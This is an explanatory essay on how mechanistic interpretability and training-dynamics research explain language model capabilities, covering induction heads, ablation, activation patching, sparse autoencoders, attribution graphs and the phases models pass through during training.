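# Causal explanations of language model capabilities from training and architecture

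## What is to be explained, and what counts as a cause

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for every piece of text that might come next. Developers train the model by running it over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights so that it predicts that text slightly better. Although this task is narrow, the resulting models can recall facts, translate, do arithmetic and pick up a new pattern from a few examples in the prompt (the text a user supplies). Researchers who study the causes of these capabilities try to find out which parts of a network produce them, and how the training, data or design made those parts form.

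This research exists because nobody wrote the instructions that a language model follows. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes neural networks as grown rather than built. Researchers can read every weight, repeat any run exactly and alter any number along the way, which is far more than a biologist can do with a cell, and still not know how the model adds two numbers.

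### Training on the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to 1. Training penalizes the model by the next-token loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. For example, if the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.25 after reading "the cat sat on the", the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The loss would be 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and 4.61 at 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A model that gave 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.8 nats at every position, which is roughly where a network with random weights begins.

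What changes the weights is the gradient: for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give a basic form of the update:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the weights at step t, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, a small number. If increasing a weight raises the loss at a rate of 2, and η is 0.001, that weight goes down by 0.002. Every other weight changes at the same time by the same rule, and the process repeats on new text.

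Just before computing its probabilities, the network computes a raw score for each token, called the logit. For the right token, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so at p = 0.25 it is −0.75. For each wrong token, the derivative is the probability the model gave to that token. The update therefore raises the right token's score and lowers the others, strongly when the model was badly wrong and very little when it was nearly certain and correct. The chain rule of calculus is used to work back through the layers and find how each weight should change. The procedure has no separate target for facts, grammar or copying. Any arrangement of weights that puts more probability on the right token lowers the loss, so a low loss isn't enough to determine which arrangement a model has ended up with.

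Most models that people use then go through post-training. Developers train them further to imitate chosen answers, or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that receive a high score. This teaches the models to behave like assistants and improves their skill at tasks such as coding.

### Inside a transformer

The usual architecture, or fixed plan of parts, is the transformer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it in a way that makes the parts easier to follow, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token first becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer then reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything earlier layers have added. The stream can have anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of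 dimensions, while a single component may use only 64 or 128 of them, so one component can leave information for a later one to pick up without the others interfering.

Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, a head's output at position i is

h(x)ᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j. The numbers Aᵢⱼ, which add up to 1 for each i, settle how much the head takes from each position. The matrices W_V and W_O settle what it takes and in what form it writes this down. Where a head reads from and what it copies are thus separate matters, and a researcher can study them separately. Between the attention layers sit feed-forward layers, which work on each position by itself. At the end an "unembedding" step turns the final state of the stream into logits. Elhage and colleagues left the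 feed-forward layers out of most of their analysis because they had made much less headway with them, so their cleanest results concern models simpler than any in commercial use.

Comparing small transformers shows what each extra layer adds. A transformer with no layers predicts the next token from the current one alone, so it can learn only pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one attention layer, earlier tokens can also affect the prediction, but only through associations between particular tokens that training has stored in the weights. Transformers with two layers develop a more general mechanism, the induction head.

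### How an induction head works

In a sequence A B … A, where A and B are any two tokens and the dots are any text in between, an induction head raises the probability that the model predicts B next. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

This takes two heads. In an earlier layer, one head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current position. The residual stream at B then encodes that the previous token was A, and the other positions likewise encode their own previous tokens. In a later layer, the induction head itself operates at the final A. It matches the current token against this stored information, attends to the position of B, and copies B into the residual stream at the end of the sequence. The unembedding turns this into a higher logit for B. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical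 Introduction to Language Models*, compare the place where the first head writes this information to a variable in an ordinary program. One part stores a value and another part reads it later, and the procedure is the same whatever the value is.

That last feature distinguishes the mechanism from a table of memorised phrases. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) included it in their definition of an induction head in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They ran models on a repeated sequence of random tokens and counted a head as an induction head if it both attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raised the attended token's logit. Statistics from the training text can't help predict random tokens, so a head that passes must be using the prompt.

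### How it works and why it formed

All of this concerns a finished model. What the two heads do explains why the model outputs B given its weights, but not why training produced those weights. Training started from random numbers and might have arrived at a different method, or at none.

Naomi Saphra, who has studied the training of language models for about a decade, makes this distinction in a Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025). She says most of her colleagues want to know how a model works, while she wants to know why it works that way. Someone might find a neuron that activates just before a model produces French, and get more French by increasing its activation. They could then control this behavior without knowing why the neuron is there or whether the next model will have one.

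Both of these inquiries are causal, because each places the thing being explained in a network of causes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on mechanistic explanation, illustrates them with human memory. Explaining how children develop the capacity to recall episodes from their lives requires a causal history, while explaining how people encode such episodes requires an account of the working parts and what they do.

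Biologists have had terms for this difference since 1961, when Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate causes from ultimate ones. One of his examples was a warbler at his place in New Hampshire that set off south on the night of August 25th. The proximate causes were the season, the weather and the bird's physiological response to them. The ultimate cause, as retold in *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians*, was that ancestors with the same heritable behaviour reproduced successfully. When Mayr asks why the bird migrated, he is asking for these earlier causes, without attributing a purpose to the bird.

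People who study training like this comparison. Saphra adapts a famous line about evolution to say that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, which is the update rule above applied to random batches of data. But the comparison is inexact. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen expanded Mayr's pair into four questions, which Nesse (2018) arranges in a table in *Tinbergen's four questions*. The table puts mechanism and individual development on the proximate side, and evolutionary history and adaptive significance on the evolutionary side. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) places training data and architecture under development, which would make them proximate, while Saphra's comparison puts them with evolution. Both placements have some basis. Training alters a single network by small steps, as growth does, with no population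 and no offspring. But what persists in the network depends a good deal on what lowers the loss, much as selection depends on what helps an organism reproduce.

A second problem is that the word "ultimate" is ambiguous. According to *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, the biologist David Haig complains that discussions of it conflate "how did it come to be so?" with "what is it for?". It is easy to confuse the same two questions when explaining networks. If an induction head raises the probability of "sat" from 0.25 to 0.9, the loss on that token drops from 1.39 to 0.11, and ordinary text is full of repeated names and phrases. This explains what the head is useful for, but it only begins to answer the historical question of how the head came to be. We still don't know why training found this solution rather than another, or why the head forms when it does. A component might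 also have lowered the loss early in training and remained after something better took over its function. Saphra calls such components vestigial.

*Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in The Gradient, shows what can go wrong when an explanation leaves out history. For centuries, Europeans who saw a small bird feeding a cuckoo chick thought it was a devout host honouring a guest. Watching the nest more closely would not have corrected this mistake. The interpretation became hard to maintain once Darwin asked how brood parasites had evolved.

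### Causes and interventions

Both inquiries need a notion of cause that an experiment can test. The usual one is interventionism, which comes from the philosopher James Woodward. As Millière and Buckner state it, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability distribution while all other variables in the system stay fixed. If X causes Y, changing Y need not change X.

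The definition is meant to exclude mere correlation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer, whose reading falls before a storm because low atmospheric pressure causes both. Moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. The intervention must also be "surgical", meaning that it affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Giving patients a drug fails this test if they recover only because taking any pill cheered them up.

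The pill example has a parallel in neural networks. If removing the head that marks each token with its predecessor makes the prediction of B collapse, that is good evidence that the head matters. But some of the damage may occur because every later layer now receives a residual stream unlike those from training. Saphra makes the same objection about her French neuron. Turning off the neuron may remove the model's French, but the neuron may also interact strongly with the rest of the model, so the harm may have little to do with the function the researcher attributed to it. Removal shows that a component has a causal effect, but more careful interventions are needed to show what kind.

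For questions about training, the clause about keeping everything else fixed should apply only to the set-up, meaning the architecture, the starting weights and the rest of the data. An experimenter cannot also hold the later course of the run constant, because changing the data at step 100 changes every weight afterwards. Nor should they want to, since the change has its effect through the later course of the run. Comparing runs with and without the change then gives its total effect, regardless of how the change produced it.

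### What makes something a mechanism

An explanation of how something works must describe how its causes are organised as well as list them. *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a minimal definition of a mechanism as parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for a phenomenon. In the induction head, the parts are two heads and a region of the residual stream, and their activities are marking, matching and copying. The organisation is mostly a matter of order, since the marking has to happen in an earlier layer for the second head to read what the first has written. Swapping the layers of the two heads would stop the copying, whereas rearranging the grains in a sandpile does not change its mass.

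Millière and Buckner use this notion to criticize a common shortcut, which they call the Re-description Fallacy. Remarks such as "it only predicts the next token" or "it is only matrix multiplication" are true of every language model at every task. They describe what the system does without identifying the parts that make it do one thing rather than another, so neither side of the debate over machine thinking can use them to settle disputes about mechanisms. A complete formula for the network would also be correct, but it wouldn't explain why a particular prompt produced a particular answer.

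A claim about a mechanism must also specify exactly what the mechanism is meant to explain. Olsson and colleagues point out that researchers use "in-context learning", improvement from information in the prompt with no change to the weights, in at least two senses. Some mean success at a particular task, such as translation, after a few examples. Others mean that loss falls as a text goes on, which Olsson and colleagues measured as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. Both differ from copying B after A in a random sequence, which the two heads fully account for. The claim that these heads also account for most in-context learning is much broader, and Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence for it as strong and causal in small attention-only models but only correlational in large ones.

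A phenomenon also doesn't determine one correct way to divide the network into parts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has a single true decomposition, just as an organism has none because scientists can study it as organs or as molecules. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. For example, one can describe the induction head mechanism as two heads or, at a lower level, as the matrices inside them, and neither description makes the other wrong.

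### What an experimenter can change

If a cause is something that makes a difference when someone changes it, the causes a researcher can test depend on what they can change. In a finished model, they can change the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a prompt. They can set these to zero or replace them with values from another prompt, then see how the output changes. The weights stay as training left them, so these experiments help explain how the model works but provide little evidence about where the mechanism came from.

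To find out how a mechanism originated, one has to change the training. Simon and colleagues list the components of training as the architecture, the data, the objective (what the loss measures), and the learning rule together with the starting weights. All of these are explicit, and an experimenter can alter any of them and train again. To study the induction head, one might remove repeated phrases from the training text, train the model to predict something other than the next token, or give the network a single attention layer, and then see whether the head still forms. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers, which makes sense because one head has to use the output of another in an earlier layer.

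The usual difficulty with such experiments is changing one ingredient at a time, rather than getting access. Text without repeated phrases will also have different word frequencies and probably different subject matter, so the placebo problem returns in another form. Two runs that differ only in their random starting weights can also produce models that generalise differently, so results from a single retrained model may be misleading. Saphra treats this variation as useful. If a structure and a behaviour occur together across many random starts, with everything else the same, a real link between them becomes much more likely. Few people can afford to train a large model many times, and it is rare even to see the internals of one such run at intermediate stages.

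### Predicting, intervening, designing

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, think the field spends too much effort patching finished models and too little asking why they developed as they did. They propose to measure progress in understanding training by what that understanding would let people do, in three steps of increasing difficulty.

The first aim is to predict a property of a model from its training set-up, before the run ends and ideally before it begins. Their example from another science is Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and concluded that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Such a moth was found more than four decades later. The second aim is to intervene, in a more practical sense than Woodward's, by noticing that a run is heading towards an undesirable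 result and redirecting it while it is under way. The third and hardest is design, in which developers would choose the properties they want in advance and construct a training procedure that reliably produces them. By this measure, the field has made the most progress with the loss, which developers can forecast reasonably well from a model's size and the amount of compute used to train it. Forecasts of particular capabilities are much less advanced.

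Biderman and colleagues regard these abilities as necessary for understanding but not sufficient. They argue that nobody would call something a theory if it gave no forecasts and no help in steering a training run. But someone could forecast a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a successful recipe by trying enough configurations, without knowing why either worked. Similarly, a barometer predicts storms quite well but doesn't explain them.

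The claim of necessity seems more open to argument. An explanation of why one training run produced a particular mechanism might be correct and still not help predict the next run, if the outcome depended on chance differences in the starting weights. Historians and evolutionary biologists often give explanations like that. Biderman and colleagues would probably reply that researchers have to choose what to explain, and that those who study a phenomenon across many random starts already treat the details of any one start as noise. That choice is reasonable for explaining why transformers in general acquire induction heads, but it is less helpful for explaining why a single very large model behaves as it does.

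## Experiments on finished models

Researchers can easily alter an activation in a finished model and observe the output, but choosing which activations to alter and interpreting the result are hard.

### Ablation

The simplest experiment is ablation, which means removing a component's output and seeing what the model can no longer do. The crudest method is to set the output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over many texts, which removes information specific to the prompt but keeps the output's typical size. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another prompt. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the choice of method can change which parts of a model seem to matter for the same task.

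Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in large models. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested this idea by mean ablation in two such models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 attention heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304). They looked for induction heads using repeated random tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had, but scored each head only on where it attended. Then they ablated the highest-scoring 1% or 3% of heads and, as a control, the same number of heads chosen at random from the same layers.

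In one task, the prompt contains ten short letter sequences, each labelled "Foo" if it repeats a pair of letters (X H X H) and "Bar" if it doesn't. The model then has to label another sequence. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Accuracy on the repetition task, ten examples | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Without the top 1% of induction heads | 59.7% | 73.4% |
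| Without a random 1% of heads | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Without the top 3% of induction heads | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Without a random 3% of heads | 79.7% | 84.1% |

Ablating about ten of Llama's 1,024 heads therefore removed most of its gain from the examples. Other tasks were less sensitive. When Llama had to distinguish pairs like "grape shark" from pairs like "couch soldier", its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 96.2% without the top 1% of heads, though it fell to 69.4% without the top 3%. For ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. On a task of separating subjective from objective sentences, ablating 1% of Llama's heads removed 63.8% of this benefit when they were induction heads and 11.8% when they were chosen at random. Hate-speech detection was an exception, where ablating induction heads didn't have a noticeably larger effect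 than ablating random heads.

Removing a head removes everything it does, so these results don't show that the copying pattern is what matters. Crosbie and Shutova therefore left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. With this block on 1% of heads, Llama scored 65.3% on the repetition task, not far above the 59.7% it scored with those heads removed. In InternLM2, the block often did more damage than removal. Crosbie and Shutova take this to mean that the heads depend on the pattern. The block may also have done more damage because it added misleading information, where mean ablation would have added something neutral. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that can't attend to its usual target has to spread its attention over other tokens.

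This is good evidence that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning in these two models. It doesn't show that they are the only contributors, and Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that no targeted ablation could show that. Ablation can also understate a component's role. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) recounts the discovery of backup heads in GPT-2 that stay mostly inactive until a researcher ablates the main heads, then take over the task.

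### Activation patching

Researchers use activation patching to find out what information a component carries. The method compares a model's runs on two prompts that differ in one respect. In an invented example, the clean prompt is "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the better continuation. The researcher measures the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" in each run.

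1. In the clean run, Mary's lead is 3.0. The researcher saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the lead is −1.0.
3. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, but replaces one head's output with the value saved from the clean run. The lead is now 1.8.

The patch moves the lead by 1.8 − (−1.0) = 2.8, out of a total difference of 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0, so the head restores 2.8/4.0 = 70% of the effect. Because the prompts differ only in which name appears twice, the information the head carries must depend on that difference, and the 70% has little to do with the head's general usefulness.

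Restoring the clean value tests whether a component is sufficient, so the percentages for different heads can add up to more than 100%. This head restores 70%, but another might restore 60% by itself if either is nearly enough. To test whether a component is necessary, researchers also patch in the opposite direction, putting the corrupted value into the clean run. If the lead only drops from 3.0 to 2.6, the model has other ways of getting the answer.

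Programs can repeat this test across a whole network. Makou and colleagues used one called ACDC, which treats the model as a graph with heads and feed-forward layers as nodes and the connections between them as edges. It resamples one edge at a time and deletes the edge if the output probabilities stay within a set threshold of the original model's. The remaining edges form the circuit. Pythia-410m, a small open model, has 80,581 edges, and a circuit for copying a repeated sequence contained about 4% of them. However, the user chooses the threshold, and moving it one step up or down made the circuits two to three times smaller or larger.

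### Testing a whole algorithm

Causal abstraction starts from a hypothesis about the whole algorithm a network uses. The researcher writes a small program with named variables and specifies which of the network's activations correspond to each variable. They then swap corresponding values in the program and the network. If the hypothesis is correct, their outputs should still match.

Suppose a model adds three numbers, and a researcher hypothesizes that it adds the first two and stores their sum at a certain place. The researcher copies the activation at that place from a run on 4 + 5 + 7 into a run on 1 + 2 + 3. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. If the place holds the sum of the last two numbers instead, the answer should be 1 + 12 = 13, and if it plays no part, the answer should stay at 6. Since 12 is not the right answer to either prompt, the model is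 unlikely to give it by accident. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps that have the predicted effect.

A high score is weaker evidence for a hypothesis when researchers allow more freedom in the mapping between variables and activations. A mapping may tie a variable to one neuron or spread it over many, and researchers often use gradient descent to search for one that works. Suppose the chosen activations still hold all three numbers separately and the model hasn't added anything yet. A sufficiently complicated mapping could read off the first two numbers and do the addition itself. To set their "sum" to 9, it could write in any pair that adds up to 9, and the model would answer 12 as predicted. The same method could produce a high score for the rival hypothesis. With no limit on the mapping, a network that solves the task could pass as an implementation of almost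 any algorithm for it.

The obvious fix is to allow only simple mappings, such as a single direction in the activations. This makes the test informative again, but it assumes that the network stores its variables in that simple form, which is part of what researchers want to find out.

### Sparse autoencoders

All of these tests require choosing which parts of the network to treat as units. A single attention head or neuron does many unrelated things on different texts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, which works as long as only a few features are active at a time.

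A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these directions. In the notation of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, it approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

where each dⱼ is a learned direction and each zⱼ is the amount of that feature present, which is zero for nearly all features on any given token. In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first part penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance. For Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features, 32 times the number of dimensions. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

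### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) presented a method for building circuits out of such features. It used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to every later one. Replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a stand-in for the original model. With the largest transcoder trained for an 18-layer test model, the stand-in predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test set excluded prompts that the original predicted incorrectly or that were easy for it.

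For a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error terms to make up the difference and hold the attention patterns fixed. One feature's direct influence on another is then the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight. An attribution graph maps these influences, keeping only those that contribute most to the output. Cutting the rest typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

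The graph describes the stand-in, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) tested such hypotheses on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, by turning groups of features up or down in the original network. For example, the model correctly gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph shows a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin as well as a more direct one. Suppressing the Texas features and activating California ones changed the model's answer to "Sacramento".

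Addition also uses parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer while another works out only its last digit, using features that respond to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promote answers ending in 5. Together they give 95 without carrying the one. When the researchers replaced the features for this pair of final digits with those for another pair, the last digit of the answer changed to match.

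In the rhyme experiment, the model completed a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" by writing "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break and activated one for "green", the probabilities for the final word changed. The same intervention at any other token had no effect. This is quite strong evidence that the features at the line break affect how the line ends, whether or not the process should be called planning. They found features of this kind in about half of the poems they examined.

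The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as successes and as a biased sample, so the cases show that such mechanisms exist in this model but not how common they are. The checks also vary in strength. The procedure guarantees that some effects of one feature on another will agree with the graph, whatever the real model does, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

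Holding attention fixed also means that the graph can show what information moved from one position to another, but not why it moved. For an induction head, the graph omits the step that finds the earlier occurrence of the current token, which is most of what makes the head interesting.

The transcoder can also misrepresent the steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a toy model whose true circuit is known. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step paths that gave the same outputs, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. The paper has only preliminary evidence of similar distortions in real language models. This fault would hide intermediate steps rather than invent them, so it casts more doubt on a direct path in a graph than on a path through an intermediate step such as Texas.

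### Different circuits that pass the same tests

Finding a circuit that passes these tests doesn't show that it is the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for others in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and the neurons of each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 ways. Causal abstraction didn't identify a single explanation either. Both of the exclusive-or algorithms they tried achieved perfect scores, at a total of 159 different placements in the network.

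It isn't obvious how this carries over to language models, which are much larger than these networks and perform far more tasks. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. But the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several functions at once, at least up to four.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2, on the task of choosing between two names that I used above for patching.

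The method searched for one circuit and then for a second, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. Each circuit chose the right name every time, even with every connection outside it set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of their combined total of distinct connections. Even without the penalty, the circuits found by 20 searches from different random starts had only 20 connections in common.

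Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits are meaningful but that researchers shouldn't call any one of them *the* mechanism. They also hold that the alternatives are active in normal operation. This is harder to establish, because a search over roughly 32,500 connections could easily find a circuit that works in isolation but that the intact model doesn't use. Deleting either of the two circuits from the full model lowered accuracy to about 46%, even though more than 90% of the other was still in place, so they aren't simply spare copies of each other.

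The circuits vary partly because the test is lenient. A circuit passes if it ranks one name above another, regardless of its predictions for the rest of the vocabulary. Using a different search method, Chen and colleagues compared this test with a stricter one, which requires the circuit to match the model's probabilities for every token. The lowest overlap between any two circuits rose from 6.4% to 34% under the stricter test. Circuits therefore seem to vary less when they have to reproduce more of the model's behaviour.

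Another reply is that circuits that look different can still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, using rare words for some and common words for others. Circuits found with rare words generally worked on common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. Swapping internal activations between rare-word and common-word prompts also left the copying intact. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two distinct rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, and the tests distinguished the two. They examined connections between whole components, so they could have missed differences at the level of features.

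Ayonrinde and Jaburi would set a higher standard, requiring a faithful explanation to match the model's intermediate activations layer by layer as well as its outputs. This would rule out many circuits that work only in isolation, but more than one explanation may remain, since the rival algorithms in the exclusive-or network had already passed a test of internal states. That ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to know which algorithm the model is running. It may not matter to someone who wants explanations mainly for prediction and control, because two explanations that support the same successful interventions are equally useful for that purpose.

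### Features in untrained networks

A different test of sparse autoencoders is whether they find convincing features in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict where the feature would be active. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones.

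This can happen because a random network still passes along the identity of each token, so an autoencoder can find a feature for, say, the word "Tuesday", which is very easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave tokens a new random vector at every occurrence, the scores fell to near chance. They also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract, while in random networks they stayed tied to one or a few. A high score is therefore not proof of learned computation, but some of the features that an autoencoder finds may still reflect it.

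Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but restricted the autoencoder's training, fixing parts of it at random values or keeping them close to their starting values. These restricted autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and did as well on targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth design recovered 43%.

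If nearly random directions can support a successful edit, then steering a model with a feature from an attribution graph doesn't prove that the feature is one of the model's own units. Confirming a more specific prediction, such as that the "rabbit" features affect the rhyme only at the line break, provides better evidence.

### What the finished model leaves out

Biderman and colleagues point out that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. Whether another model has the same circuit depends partly on how similar two circuits must be to count as the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared Pythia models trained from different random starts. He found heads that attend to the preceding token in all four sizes he studied, but they were not consistently in the same positions. A list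 of head numbers from one model may therefore be useless for another, even if both contain the same kind of mechanism.

Repeating the analysis on more models would show how widespread a mechanism is, but not why training produced it. The rhyme features in Claude 3.5 Haiku might exist because choosing the last word first makes the rest of a line easier to predict, or because post-training rewarded good verse. Suppressing the features at the line break would have the same effect in either case.

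## Watching mechanisms form during training

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights that developers save partway through training. Researchers can compare checkpoints from one run to see when a mechanism appeared and what else changed around that time. The evidence is observational because the researchers don't interfere with the run. Many of these studies use Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints each. A Pythia run takes 143,000 steps and covers about 300 billion tokens, so 1,000 steps is roughly 2 billion tokens.

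### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues tracked their in-context learning score (the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th) in 34 transformers throughout training. The score is negative if the extra context helps the model predict later tokens. A score of −0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, since e^0.4 ≈ 1.5.

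In models with more than one layer, the gap stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens, rose to about 0.4 by 5 billion, and then hardly changed. It ended up nearly the same in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve has a bump there. One-layer transformers, which can't form induction heads, had no bump and never developed much in-context learning.

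Changes in individual predictions also fit this explanation. Olsson and colleagues tested the models on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. After the bump, the models were better at completing "Dursleys", a name that occurs several times. They were worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A mechanism that copies whatever followed a word last time would make this mistake, but a general improvement in language skills probably wouldn't cause it.

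Two abrupt changes are unlikely to coincide by chance in so many models, and no change in the learning rate was scheduled at that point. But the induction heads may not have produced the whole improvement. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned around then to use one layer's output in another. Induction heads require this, but so would many other mechanisms. They also had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, so events some distance apart in training could look simultaneous.

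After the bump, the gap stays at 0.4 while predictions at the 50th token keep improving, so predictions at the 500th must be improving too, perhaps through new mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider their case stronger for the moment of the change than for the end of training. Later work supports this caution. Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that in-context learning can fade with further training, and Yin and Steinhardt reported in 2025 that larger models rely more on other attention heads for few-shot tasks. Crosbie and Shutova's ablations still show that induction heads contribute in two fairly large models, so the remaining dispute is over how much.

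### What models learn first

Models learn a good deal before any induction head forms. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), by Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen, compared models' predictions with simple frequency counts. The earliest predictions resembled the overall frequency of each token, whatever the context. They then shifted towards pair frequencies, or how often each token follows the current one, and later moved away from those too.

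Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended this to sequences of up to five words and to other architectures. They trained 18 small models, six from different random starts for each of three architectures: the transformer, Mamba (a state-space model, which compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size) and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). They also used existing transformers of up to 12 billion weights, for a total of 1,418 combinations of model and checkpoint. The match between the models' predictions and single-word frequencies peaked first, followed by the match with pairs and then with longer and longer sequences. From step 80 onwards, the 18 models' predictions correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures.

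A correlation with five-word sequences isn't very informative by itself, because any good predictor of English will agree with the statistics of English. The declines in correlation are more informative. Predictions moved away from single-word frequencies while they were improving, which suggests that the models had been using a cruder rule earlier. The 18 models were trained on the same text in the same order, which may have made them more alike, but models trained on a different collection of text went through the same phases. Mamba and RWKV went through the phases in the same order without a transformer's attention heads, so that order can't depend on attention heads.

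The order in which a model learns patterns probably depends on how much each one lowers the loss. Single-token frequencies help at every position, whereas any particular five-word sequence is rare and contributes little to the gradient. But the stages may also affect one another. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* trained small transformers on artificial sequences whose statistics had to be inferred from the prompt. The models first gave every token equal probability, then used single-token frequencies, then switched rapidly to using pairs. The study also found evidence that the simpler solution delayed the better one.

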